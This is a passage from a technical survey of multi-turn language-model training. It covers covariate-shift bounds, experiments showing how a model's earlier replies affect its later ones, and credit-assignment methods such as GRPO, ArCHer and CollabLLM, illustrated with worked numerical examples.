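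Each deviation now counts once, and the bound grows linearly, from 0.10 for 5 turns to 0.40 for 20. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, these figures all halve. The same paper's experiments use a single score between 0 and 1, given after at most seven rounds. At a deviation of 0.02, Theorem 3.1 would allow a difference of 0.56 over seven rounds, whereas the linear bound allows 0.14.

Much of the contrast comes from adding up losses over turns. When every turn has a reward, the total can be four times as large over 20 turns as over 5, so more reward can be lost. The quadratic bound per turn rises from 0.06 at 5 turns to 0.21 at 20, which is also roughly linear.

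### What stored histories leave out

An exact identity, the performance difference lemma, shows where static-context training goes wrong. Sham Kakade and John Langford published it in 2002. Let the learner write the first $h$ replies of a conversation and the reference policy write the rest. With $h = 0$ the expected reward is $J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and with $h = H$ it is $J(\pi)$. Raising $h$ by one hands a single further reply to the learner. After history $s$, this changes the expected final reward by

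$$g_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[Q_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[Q_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,y)\big]$$

This is the learner's advantage at that history, with the reference policy continuing the conversation. Adding up the changes gives the lemma:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[g_h(s)\big]$$

Ross and colleagues prove their linear bound with the same gradual handover. In the lemma, the learner wrote all the replies before turn $h$, so the histories are the learner's. Training on stored conversations averages over $d_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ instead, so it gives the histories the wrong weights even if it scores each reply correctly.

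The two-turn example shows how misleading this can be. Let the reward be 1 if the second reply is good and 0 otherwise. As before, the learner's second reply is good with probability 0.95 after a clean first turn and 0.40 after a flawed one. Suppose the reference policy manages 0.90 and 0.70. The learner's advantage at turn 2 is then $+0.05$ after a clean turn and $-0.30$ after a flawed one, and its average depends on how often each occurs:

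$$\text{stored histories:} \quad 0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.30 = +0.0325$$

$$\text{its own histories:} \quad 0.70 \times 0.05 - 0.30 \times 0.30 = -0.055$$

A developer who trains on the last turn would see an improvement of about 3 points when there is actually a loss of 5.5. The learner's extra flaws at turn 1 lower the score by another 5 points, which last-turn training does not account for. The learner scores 78.5 percent in its own conversations, and the reference policy scores 89 percent.

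The error shrinks quickly if the learner stays close to the reference policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard argument for the tokens of a single text, and it works equally well for turns. Assume that the final reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the two policies' replies differ by at most $\delta$ after every history. The advantage $g_h$ is then at most $\delta$ in size, and the histories at turn $h$ differ by at most $(h-1)\delta$. The error at each turn is at most the product of the two, which makes the total

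$$\text{error} \leq \sum_{h=1}^{H} (h-1)\,\delta^2 = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\delta^2$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, the error bound is 0.004 for 5 turns and 0.076 for 20. Halving $\delta$ halves the learner's possible gain at each turn but cuts the error bound to a quarter. So if an update is small enough that its apparent improvement on stored histories exceeds the bound, the improvement is real. This is why PPO and similar algorithms keep updates small. However, small updates help only if the learner produces new histories after each one. If the stored histories stay fixed, many small updates can take the learner far from the policy that produced them.

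Unlike Theorem 3.1, which limits the whole difference between two policies, this bound limits the error in a sum of $H$ separate estimates, each of which may average over the wrong histories. It is therefore quadratic in the horizon even with one reward at the end. An early deviation increases this error more than a late one, since it alters the histories behind all the later estimates. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes an algorithm that allows less deviation at early tokens than at late ones and keeps a running budget for the total.

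The formal guarantees are weak for long texts. In an example with 4,096 tokens and a very small divergence at each, the standard bound on the error is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. *Trust Region Masking* tightens this to 8.2, which still guarantees nothing. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound that depends on the average divergence instead of the largest, which makes it tighter for long replies. A conversation has far fewer turns than a text has tokens, but each turn deviates correspondingly more.

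### Whether quadratic growth is inevitable

All these bounds hold the error or deviation per turn fixed as the conversation gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this makes behaviour cloning look worse than it is. Suppose the total reward for a conversation lies between 0 and $R$, and the expert always gives the same reply to the same history. The learner can earn less than the expert only if it replies differently at some turn. The probability of that is at most $H\varepsilon$, so the learner's expected shortfall is at most $RH\varepsilon$. If the reward at each turn can be up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound becomes Ross and Bagnell's $H^2\varepsilon$.

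But longer conversations also contain more to learn from. A thousand conversations of 20 turns hold 20,000 expert replies, compared with 5,000 in a thousand conversations of 5 turns. If the learner uses the same parameters at every turn, all of these replies help to reduce $\varepsilon$. Should $\varepsilon$ fall in proportion to $1/H$, one factor of $H$ cancels. Foster and colleagues prove that something like this happens. For $n$ recorded conversations and a set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner can choose from, the shortfall is at most of the order of

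$$\frac{R \,\log |\Pi|}{n}$$

The bound depends on the number of turns only through $R$. With a single final reward, $R$ stays the same however long the conversation is, so the bound doesn't grow. With a reward at every turn, the bound grows linearly with the number of turns, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are recoverable.

The result requires the learner to train with log loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability and is the usual loss for fine-tuning language models on examples. The set $\Pi$ must also contain the expert, a condition called realizability. The learner must share parameters across turns, because a separate policy for each turn would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $H$. If the expert samples its replies, as language models usually do, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, though the horizon still adds no separate penalty.

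Whether mistakes are recoverable matters less in this analysis. For Ross and colleagues, it makes the difference between quadratic and linear growth, provided the learner trains on the states it reaches itself. Foster and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that queries the expert interactively can improve on behaviour cloning with log loss in the worst case, even where mistakes are easy to correct. Interaction can still help in particular problems. When Foster and colleagues trained a model to generate strings of correctly matched brackets, its shortfall rose with the horizon, which is consistent with their theory if longer strings require a more complex policy.

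Realizability is the condition most open to doubt. A small model trained on conversations by a much larger one, or by people, may be unable to match their responses in every situation. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*. A learner that can't avoid mistakes should make the least harmful ones, and they argue that it can find out which mistakes do the most harm only by interacting with the environment. For example, an assistant that lacks the expert's knowledge of printers might do better to ask a question than to imitate a confident diagnosis. The expert's transcripts include the diagnosis but don't show what happens after a poor imitation of it.

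The result also concerns imitation, so it applies fairly directly to a model fine-tuned on good conversations, because the model's histories come to resemble the recorded ones as the data grow. Successful preference training changes the learner's histories, however many conversations the developer collects. Neither the quadratic bounds nor Foster and colleagues' theorem determines how much this harms later replies. The harm depends on how well the learner continues from its own earlier replies, including mistakes, and has to be measured.

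## What a model's earlier replies do to its later ones

The two-turn example assumed that a model replies much worse after its own mistakes than after a clean history. To measure the drop in real models, researchers edit a conversation's history and compare what the model writes next.

### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Much of this work builds on a test that leaves the model's earlier replies unedited. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that a user reveals one message at a time. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long it takes until he has 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take the boy to be ready for the snowball fight, and supplies the numbers later. A user simulator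 chooses which piece to reveal next. The assistant may attempt an answer at any turn, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out.

Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format. They scored 39 percent lower on average when the instruction came in pieces, one at a time, than when it came whole in one message. Rewording explains little of this drop, since the models kept 95 percent of their original score when a single message listed all the pieces. On a given instruction, sending the pieces one at a time lowered the score of a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) by 16 percent and more than doubled the gap between its good and bad runs. Two models also tried a translation task, where each new piece can stand alone, and scored no lower when the pieces came one at a time.

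Laban and colleagues think that models guess before they have enough information and then stick with the guess. Coding and arithmetic conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first answered in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first answered in the final fifth. Answers also grew longer from one attempt to the next, and even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than those written from a single message. These are correlations, because the timing of the answers was left to the model, which may answer early on particular kinds of problem.

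Better evidence comes from two variants in which the user repeats earlier information. The scores cover four of the tasks:

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| In full, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
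| One piece at a time, then everything again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

After the final restatement, the model has all the information in one message, as it does with the list. Yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than with the list, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The only difference is the preceding conversation, which contains both the user's fragments and the model's own replies, so the comparison doesn't show which of them lowers the scores. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute such losses to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. If they are right, deleting the model's replies should leave some of the loss.

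### Errors planted in the history

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, it completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. At 99 percent accuracy per step, that probability falls to about one half after 69 steps. Long tasks would therefore often fail even if mistakes had no effect on later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether $p$ itself also falls once the history contains mistakes.

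The task is deliberately simple. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn then declined.

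Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, which they attribute to the length of the context. Larger models lost less accuracy this way, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. Length cannot explain this further drop, because the histories had the same format and number of turns whatever their error rate.

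The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. These models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task and may weaken the tendency to continue text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Ordinary models still self-conditioned when prompted to work step by step, so writing out reasoning was not enough to remove the effect.

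Thinking probably does not protect models in general. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found performance drops of 10 to 20 percent. The new errors resembled the old ones in structure, and the effect persisted even when a model had correctly judged the earlier attempt wrong. In Laban and colleagues' test, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. A running total is an easy case because the model can do each step without relying on its previous answer being right, but a half-finished program is harder to ignore.

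Planted errors also do harm when the user says nothing about them. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave models a history in which the assistant answered wrongly and the user asked the question again. In other trials, the user suggested the wrong answer. Both kinds of mistake can mislead a model. With such mistakes in the context, the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding. In tests on smaller models, raising the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14 percent. Even when the example was correct, models tended to repeat its approach instead of finding other valid solutions.

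*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used more natural conversations. Each of its 801 questions on medicine, finance and law follows one to four related questions, which the model answers itself. The factual score of Qwen-2.5-7B, which combines accuracy and completeness, was 19.9 when the model was asked only the final questions and 17.7 when it was asked them at the end of a conversation. For 100 of the finance questions, annotators replaced the model's earlier answers with verified ones they had written. The model then did better than it had with its own answers in the history, and better than with no history.

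A conversation's history can therefore help or harm, depending on what it contains. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-4o on 85 questions that it answered well in isolation. Unrelated but true statements in the previous turn did the least damage, unrelated errors did more, and errors on the topic of the question did the most. But they deliberately varied the quality of the earlier replies, not who wrote them, so bad replies from another model might have done just as much damage as the model's own.

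The errors researchers plant may not resemble a model's real mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to correct artificial errors and found that this did little to help them correct their own. Nam and colleagues reduced the problem in mathematics and coding by planting each model's most common wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests they planted wrong options at random, and these also did harm.

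### Taking earlier replies away

Researchers can also test the effect of earlier replies by deleting them, which avoids having to invent errors. Huang and colleagues had four models continue real conversations from two public collections, with different parts of the history removed, and used GPT-5 to judge the results. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a placeholder, while keeping the user's messages, lowered quality modestly. Replacing the replies with one-sentence summaries often gave better results than keeping the full text. Removing the entire history, including the user's messages, lowered quality substantially.

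The assistant's replies in these collections came from other models, mostly ChatGPT, so the main comparison used stored histories rather than each model's own replies. Huang and colleagues also tested feeding each model's own replies back into the conversation, and deleting those replies often made no difference to quality. But on arithmetic problems split up as Laban and colleagues did, deleting them recovered part of the lost accuracy.

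Huang and colleagues also looked for individual cases of harm, which they call context pollution. In one, a user asks for code to group data with one method and later requests a different method, and the model carries over a setting that only suited the first. A language model acting as judge flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14 percent) as polluted. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again, all 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was close to certain in advance, because code cannot carry over from a reply that has been removed. Some of the cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the history unchanged.

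*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) compares revisions of a text made with and without the record of earlier drafts, keeping the current draft and feedback the same. On a task that requires an exact length, deleting the record raised the chance of breaking out of a repeated pattern at the next edit by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Most of the revisions still failed to meet the requirements in the end, so a large effect on the next reply does not necessarily change the outcome, which is what the final reward measures. On other tasks, the change in how often models broke out ranged from a 61-point decrease to a 36-point increase.

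The most thorough experiment of this kind is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They ran an extended version of Laban and colleagues' test, with 627 instructions, on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. On a scale from 0 to 1, revealing the task piece by piece lowered scores by 0.137 (Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen), so the problem persists in newer models. They then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again.

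Replacing the model's earlier replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 over 2,973 conversations. The gain of 0.027 (95 percent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is probably real, but it is only about a seventh of the average loss from revealing the task in pieces. The earlier replies may have caused more of the loss than that, because replacing them removes useful work along with mistakes, and the gain is the net effect. In the tasks with pass-or-fail scores, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

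The balance depends heavily on the task and the model. Scores rose by 0.223 for calls to software tools, where all five models gained, and fell by 0.133 for coding, perhaps because new code can build on an earlier draft. DeepSeek lost 0.149 on average, while the other four models gained. Some models may also handle a history of nothing but "Acknowledged" badly simply because assistants don't normally reply that way.

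A shorter history alone could make the last reply easier for the model. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. They matched the number of words, which can differ considerably from the number of tokens the model processes. Still, the near-identical results make length an unlikely explanation.

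### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues next tested which replies matter. In 237 conversations, they replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and had the model rewrite all its later replies to the same user messages. They did this for every earlier reply, which came to about six edits per conversation. In 63.7 percent of the conversations, at least one edit raised the final score.

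That figure exaggerates how often a single reply is to blame. Li and colleagues chose these conversations because the model had done worse in them than when given the full instruction. In the pass-or-fail tasks, all of them had scored zero, so no edit could lower the score. Each conversation also had several chances to improve. If every rewritten ending had a 15 percent chance of success regardless of the edit, 62 percent of the conversations would have at least one success after six attempts. Rewritten endings do vary somewhat by chance, even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of the most effective edits twice more, 17 gave a different kind of result at least once.

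The control for this is to rewrite the later replies without editing any earlier one. On 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations, editing one reply and then rewriting the later ones scored 0.085 higher on average than rewriting alone, with a confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 127 made no difference and 35 did harm. Replacing all the earlier replies in the same conversations had a much larger effect, scoring about 0.36 higher than rewriting the last reply with the earlier ones unedited. So earlier replies do influence the outcome of failed conversations, at least for this model, but most single replies make no difference. There is also no simple rule for finding the ones that matter. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it.

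In all these edits, the user's messages stay as recorded, although a real user would have reacted to the new reply. This distorts the result most when the edited reply is a question. In the printer conversation, "Has anything changed recently?" is valuable because it leads the user to mention the router. If someone replaces the question with "Acknowledged" and replays the conversation, the user still mentions the router, so the question seems to have contributed nothing. The Q-value of a reply averages over what users would say next, so the effect of an edit is not a difference between two Q-values. The distortion is probably smaller in Li and colleagues' conversations than in ordinary ones, because their simulated user works through a fixed set of pieces.

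Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, locate the faulty turn while the conversation is still going on. They treat the assistant's understanding as a list of requirements, one from each exchange, and assume that the user wants one option $x$ from a known set. When the user rejects a proposal, their method, Loci, scores each recorded requirement $i$ by the probability that it wrongly excluded what the user wants:

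$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\big[1 - \ell_i(x)\big]$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if option $x$ meets the requirement and 0 if it does not, and $b(x)$ is the probability, after the rejection, that $x$ is the right option. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a traveller wants a nonstop flight before 6 p.m. for under $300, and the traveller rejects the only flight that fits. Of the four other flights, two break only the time requirement, one breaks only the nonstop requirement, and one breaks both the nonstop and price requirements. If each recorded requirement is right with probability 0.9 and all errors are equally plausible, the last flight is one ninth as likely to be right as each of the others, because it requires two errors instead of one. The scores are 0.64 for time, 0.36 for nonstop and 0.04 for price. Depending on how high the highest score is, the assistant drops the requirement with that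 score, checks it with the user or carries on.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on games of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B played both sides and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to find the answer with Loci, and 41.8 if it started over. Llama was also poor at diagnosing its own conversations. Recovery was 41 percent shorter when Loci chose which requirements to check than when Llama did. Llama may have missed its errors because of the same misreading that caused them.

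These results may not contradict the advice of Laban and colleagues, who tell users to start a new conversation when a model gets lost and to collect everything they have said into the first message. The restart in Twenty Questions is different because it throws the user's answers away. How much a restart hurts depends on how hard the lost information is to recover. In dialogues about bookings such as hotels, where one question recovers a lost requirement, restarting took 3.2 interactions, compared with 2.6 for Loci. Loci needs a known set of options and a user who does not change their mind, so it does not apply directly to open-ended conversation.

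### Continuing a conversation that another model began

When a company upgrades its assistant, the new model may have to continue conversations that the old one began. Khraishi and colleagues recommend that companies first replay old conversations through the new model and compare its scores with those it gets when the earlier replies are its own. In their experiments, two numbers per model accounted for at least 70 percent of the variation in the effects of switching. One measured how a model's earlier replies affect other models that take over, and the other measured how the model is affected when it takes over from others. The first was moderately consistent between their two tests, with a correlation of about 0.6, and the second was much less consistent, at about 0.2. A model that performs well after taking over on one task may therefore perform badly on another, so a company would have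 to test the tasks it cares about.

A model can also pass a test when it continues its own history but fail when it continues someone else's. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports simulations in which an agent's goal changes after 16 steps. Most of the newer models kept to their goal when they had acted from the beginning, but most of these same models drifted when they continued a prefilled record that included the change. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and GPT-5.1 did not drift at all.

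### Harm without a training mismatch

Researchers can edit a conversation's history to measure how much a flaw in it worsens the model's later replies. This measurement cannot show whether flaws are more common in the model's own histories than in its training data, because a model trained entirely on its own conversations, flaws included, could still do worse after a flaw. Outsiders also cannot inspect the conversations that commercial models were trained on.

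One reason a model's earlier replies affect its later ones is that a flawed history can mislead any reader. Another is that people tend to be consistent, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns to be consistent too. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) places a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measures how this shifts its answer to a different question. The shift also appears in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants, so preference training on stored conversations cannot have caused it there.

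If consistency is the cause, changing who writes the histories may not be enough. A model trained to imitate its own conversations would also learn to repeat the mistakes in them. Rewarding the outcome would instead encourage the model to abandon a wrong answer, which fits Sinha and colleagues' first explanation for the Qwen3 result. Training can reduce the loss in performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to perform as well in conversation as they did from a single message, and recovered 92 to 100 percent of that single-message performance. But their method also gives the model better replies to learn from. Isolating the effect of the histories would require training copies of the same model on histories by different authors, while keeping the users, the training objective and the source of the target replies the same.

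## Which turn earned the reward: credit assignment over a conversation

A model that trains only on its own conversations can still learn the wrong lesson from them. If a ten-turn conversation ends badly, one reply may be at fault and the other nine may have been good. Credit assignment means working out how much each turn contributed to the outcome. This problem is separate from covariate shift because it concerns the score a reply receives in training, regardless of who wrote the earlier turns.

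| Author of the history | Score judges the reply by itself | Score reflects the end of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | DPO on the last turn, or RLHF on stored prompts | New replies to stored histories, each with rollouts to the end |
| The learner | Live conversations in which a reward model scores each reply as it appears | Live conversations in which the final reward trains every reply |

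Credit assignment is hardest at turn 1, because the whole conversation lies between the reply and the reward. The learner cannot have caused any covariate shift by then. Shift is worst at the last turn, when the history contains more of the learner's own replies than at any earlier turn, but credit assignment is easier there because no later turns have to be considered.

### A guess and a question

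Suppose a user asks an assistant to move the meeting with Sam to Friday, and the calendar contains two such meetings. The assistant can pick one and move it, or it can ask which one the user means. A guess is right half the time, and after a wrong guess the user gets the mistake fixed in only 20 percent of cases. If the assistant asks, the user answers clearly 90 percent of the time. The assistant then succeeds with probability 0.9 after a clear answer and 0.4 after an unclear one. The Q-values are

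$$Q(\text{guess}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85$$

A rater who sees only the two replies has to compare a finished task with a question. If the guess seems better by one point of reward, raters prefer it about 73 percent of the time, and both DPO and RLHF make guessing more likely. A model that asks half the time succeeds in 72.5 percent of conversations. If training on these labels makes it always guess, its success rate falls to 60 percent, whereas training on the Q-values could have raised it to 85 percent. The raters correctly judged the replies they saw, but their labels contain no information about what happens next.

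Asking is not always better than guessing, because the Q-value depends on the policy that continues the conversation. If the assistant succeeded only 60 percent of the time after a clear answer, the Q-value of asking would be $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$, slightly less than that of guessing.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested preference labels based on the outcome one exchange later. They took real search queries for which annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A simulated user replied to each candidate question, the model gave its final answer, and the researchers ranked the candidates by how many users got the answer they wanted. A direct answer won ties, to discourage needless questions. DPO on these labels gave F1 scores of 32.8,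 36.5 and 33.9 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences ranked the same candidates instead, the scores were 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5.

Every model in that comparison always asked a question, so the comparison shows that single-turn labels poorly distinguish useful questions from useless ones, but it does not test whether they favour guesses over questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer. These asked about 60 percent of the time and scored between 24.3 and 29.1, better than models that always answered directly but worse than those that always asked.

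The DPO loss works with any ranking, and in this experiment, with labels based on later outcomes, it taught models to ask better questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey of agents that search the web and write reports, argue that DPO on individual steps is "inherently myopic" because it cannot trace later success or failure to an earlier decision. That is true if the labels come from someone comparing the steps in isolation.

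### One score for the whole conversation

The simplest solution is to give every reply in a conversation the same score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, has the learner produce a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

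$A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$, or how much better it did than the learner's average. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, every token receives this same advantage if the reward comes only at the end. To apply GRPO to dialogue, one can treat each output as a complete conversation, with all the conversations in a group starting from the same first message. In a group of four conversations, two of which succeed, every reply in the successful ones gets +1 and every reply in the failed ones gets −1. An assistant that asks Sam's colleague the right question and then moves the wrong meeting gets −1 for both turns.

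Over many conversations, such accidents largely cancel out, and replies that tend to lead to success get more credit, but variance makes the differences hard to estimate from only a few conversations. In the meeting example, each conversation has a reward of 0 or 1, and the average rewards for the two openings differ by 0.25. It takes about 24 conversations with each opening for the estimated difference to be twice its standard error. Longer conversations add more noise to the credit for each reply because they have more turns.

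GRPO needs no second network to predict rewards, but it usually needs more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In dialogue, each sample also requires a user at every turn. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which biases training toward prompts on which almost all samples succeed or almost all fail. If one conversation in eight fails, the failed conversation's advantage is −2.65, compared with −1 if half fail. If all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing. The original objective also averages over the tokens in each output, so a token in a long conversation would count for less than one in a short conversation.

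### A learned critic

A critic is a network that predicts the final reward from a conversation that is still going on. It can credit a reply as soon as the user has responded, without waiting for the end. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train one network for the Q-value and another for the value $V(s)$, the average Q-value of the replies the learner would give after history $s$. The two networks learn from each other's predictions by minimizing

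$$\big(Q(s_h, y_h) - r_h - \gamma V(s_{h+1})\big)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \big(V(s_h) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[Q(s_h, y)]\big)^2$$

Here $r_h$ is any reward given at turn $h$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. The learner then trains much as in single-turn RLHF, except that the advantage $Q - V$ replaces the reward model's score. For a model that asks about the meeting half the time, $V$ is 0.725, so the advantage is +0.125 for asking and −0.125 for guessing.

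The critic reduces variance because it averages over many earlier conversations. When the user gives a clear answer, an accurate critic credits the question with 0.9, whether or not the assistant then makes a mistake. The learner now needs about 12 conversations with each opening, instead of 24, to tell the two apart as reliably as before. But errors in the critic introduce bias. If the critic wrongly values a clear answer at 0.6, it credits the question with 0.58, and the guess looks better no matter how many conversations the learner has.

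ArCHer's critic scores complete replies, whereas most earlier critics for language models scored every token. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the critic's error that is smaller for complete replies by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6. The factor compares upper bounds, so the actual difference in error may be smaller.

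In games of Twenty Questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. Better credit assignment may explain only part of this difference, because ArCHer also trains repeatedly on stored conversations, while PPO discards its conversations after each round. When Zhou and colleagues limited ArCHer to the latest 48 conversations in a similar game about cities, training became unstable.

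They also tested ArCHer on a fixed set of conversations, where the learner cannot try out replies that the critic overvalues. Their basic method for training the policy scored −20, losing essentially every game, while imitating the best tenth of the conversations scored −15.4. A version that kept the learner close to the stored replies did better, at −14.1. Most of these experiments used GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters, so the scores are out of date, but a learner of any size can exploit a critic's errors.

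### Simulated continuations

Instead of training a critic, one can play the conversation on from each candidate reply and see how it ends. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, call the resulting average a multiturn-aware reward. With $K$ continuations, it is

$$\hat{Q}(s_h, y_h) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R\big(s^{(k)}\big)$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the transcript of the $k$-th continuation and $R$ is a score for the whole conversation. The score adds up success at the task, a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and a penalty for making the user read and write too much. A language model plays the user.

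This estimate doesn't rely on a critic that could be wrong, but it is noisy and takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues use three continuations per reply and stop each one after two further turns. For a five-turn conversation with two candidate replies at each turn, this adds 60 exchanges. In the meeting example, with three continuations of each reply, the question would score higher than the guess 60 percent of the time, tie with it 29 percent and score lower 11 percent. A graded score like theirs may be less noisy than a reward of 0 or 1. Stopping after two turns also biases the estimate, because a reply gets no credit for benefits that appear later. A simulator that behaves unlike real users biases every estimate.

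Wu and colleagues describe their reward as causal and earlier multi-turn methods as correlational. This contrast seems overstated. When a policy samples its reply at random given the history, no hidden variable influences both the reply and the outcome, so a good critic estimates the same Q-value by a different method.

One of their examples resembles the meeting problem. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also removes common words, which the user did not request, and the other is a question about the user's preferences. A language model rating helpfulness rated the program higher. A check for whether the task was solved gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When the conversation was continued for two or three turns, the question scored much higher.

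Wu and colleagues trained their models from Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with the original model prompted to ask questions. The best version of CollabLLM solved 13.0 percent of coding problems, compared with 11.0 percent for the prompted model, and 16.5 percent of mathematics problems, compared with 12.5 percent. On document writing, it scored 36.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a target text, while the prompted model scored 35.0. The paper's headline improvement of 18.5 percent is the average of these relative gains. The paper also reports a 46.3 percent gain in interactivity, but the training reward included a similar rating. In a separate comparison on document writing, the multiturn-aware reward worked better than three rewards for the immediate reply.

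Wu and colleagues then tested the model with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three anonymous assistants: CollabLLM, the original Llama model or the prompted one. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original model. The share of users who rated their document very good was 56.9 percent with CollabLLM and 39.3 percent with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while those of CollabLLM rose.

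This is better evidence than a simulator can give, but no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead and how much from other parts of the training. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. On a set of questions about short texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original model, but it directly answered only 72 percent of the clear questions, compared with 90 percent for the original.

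### Mixing signals

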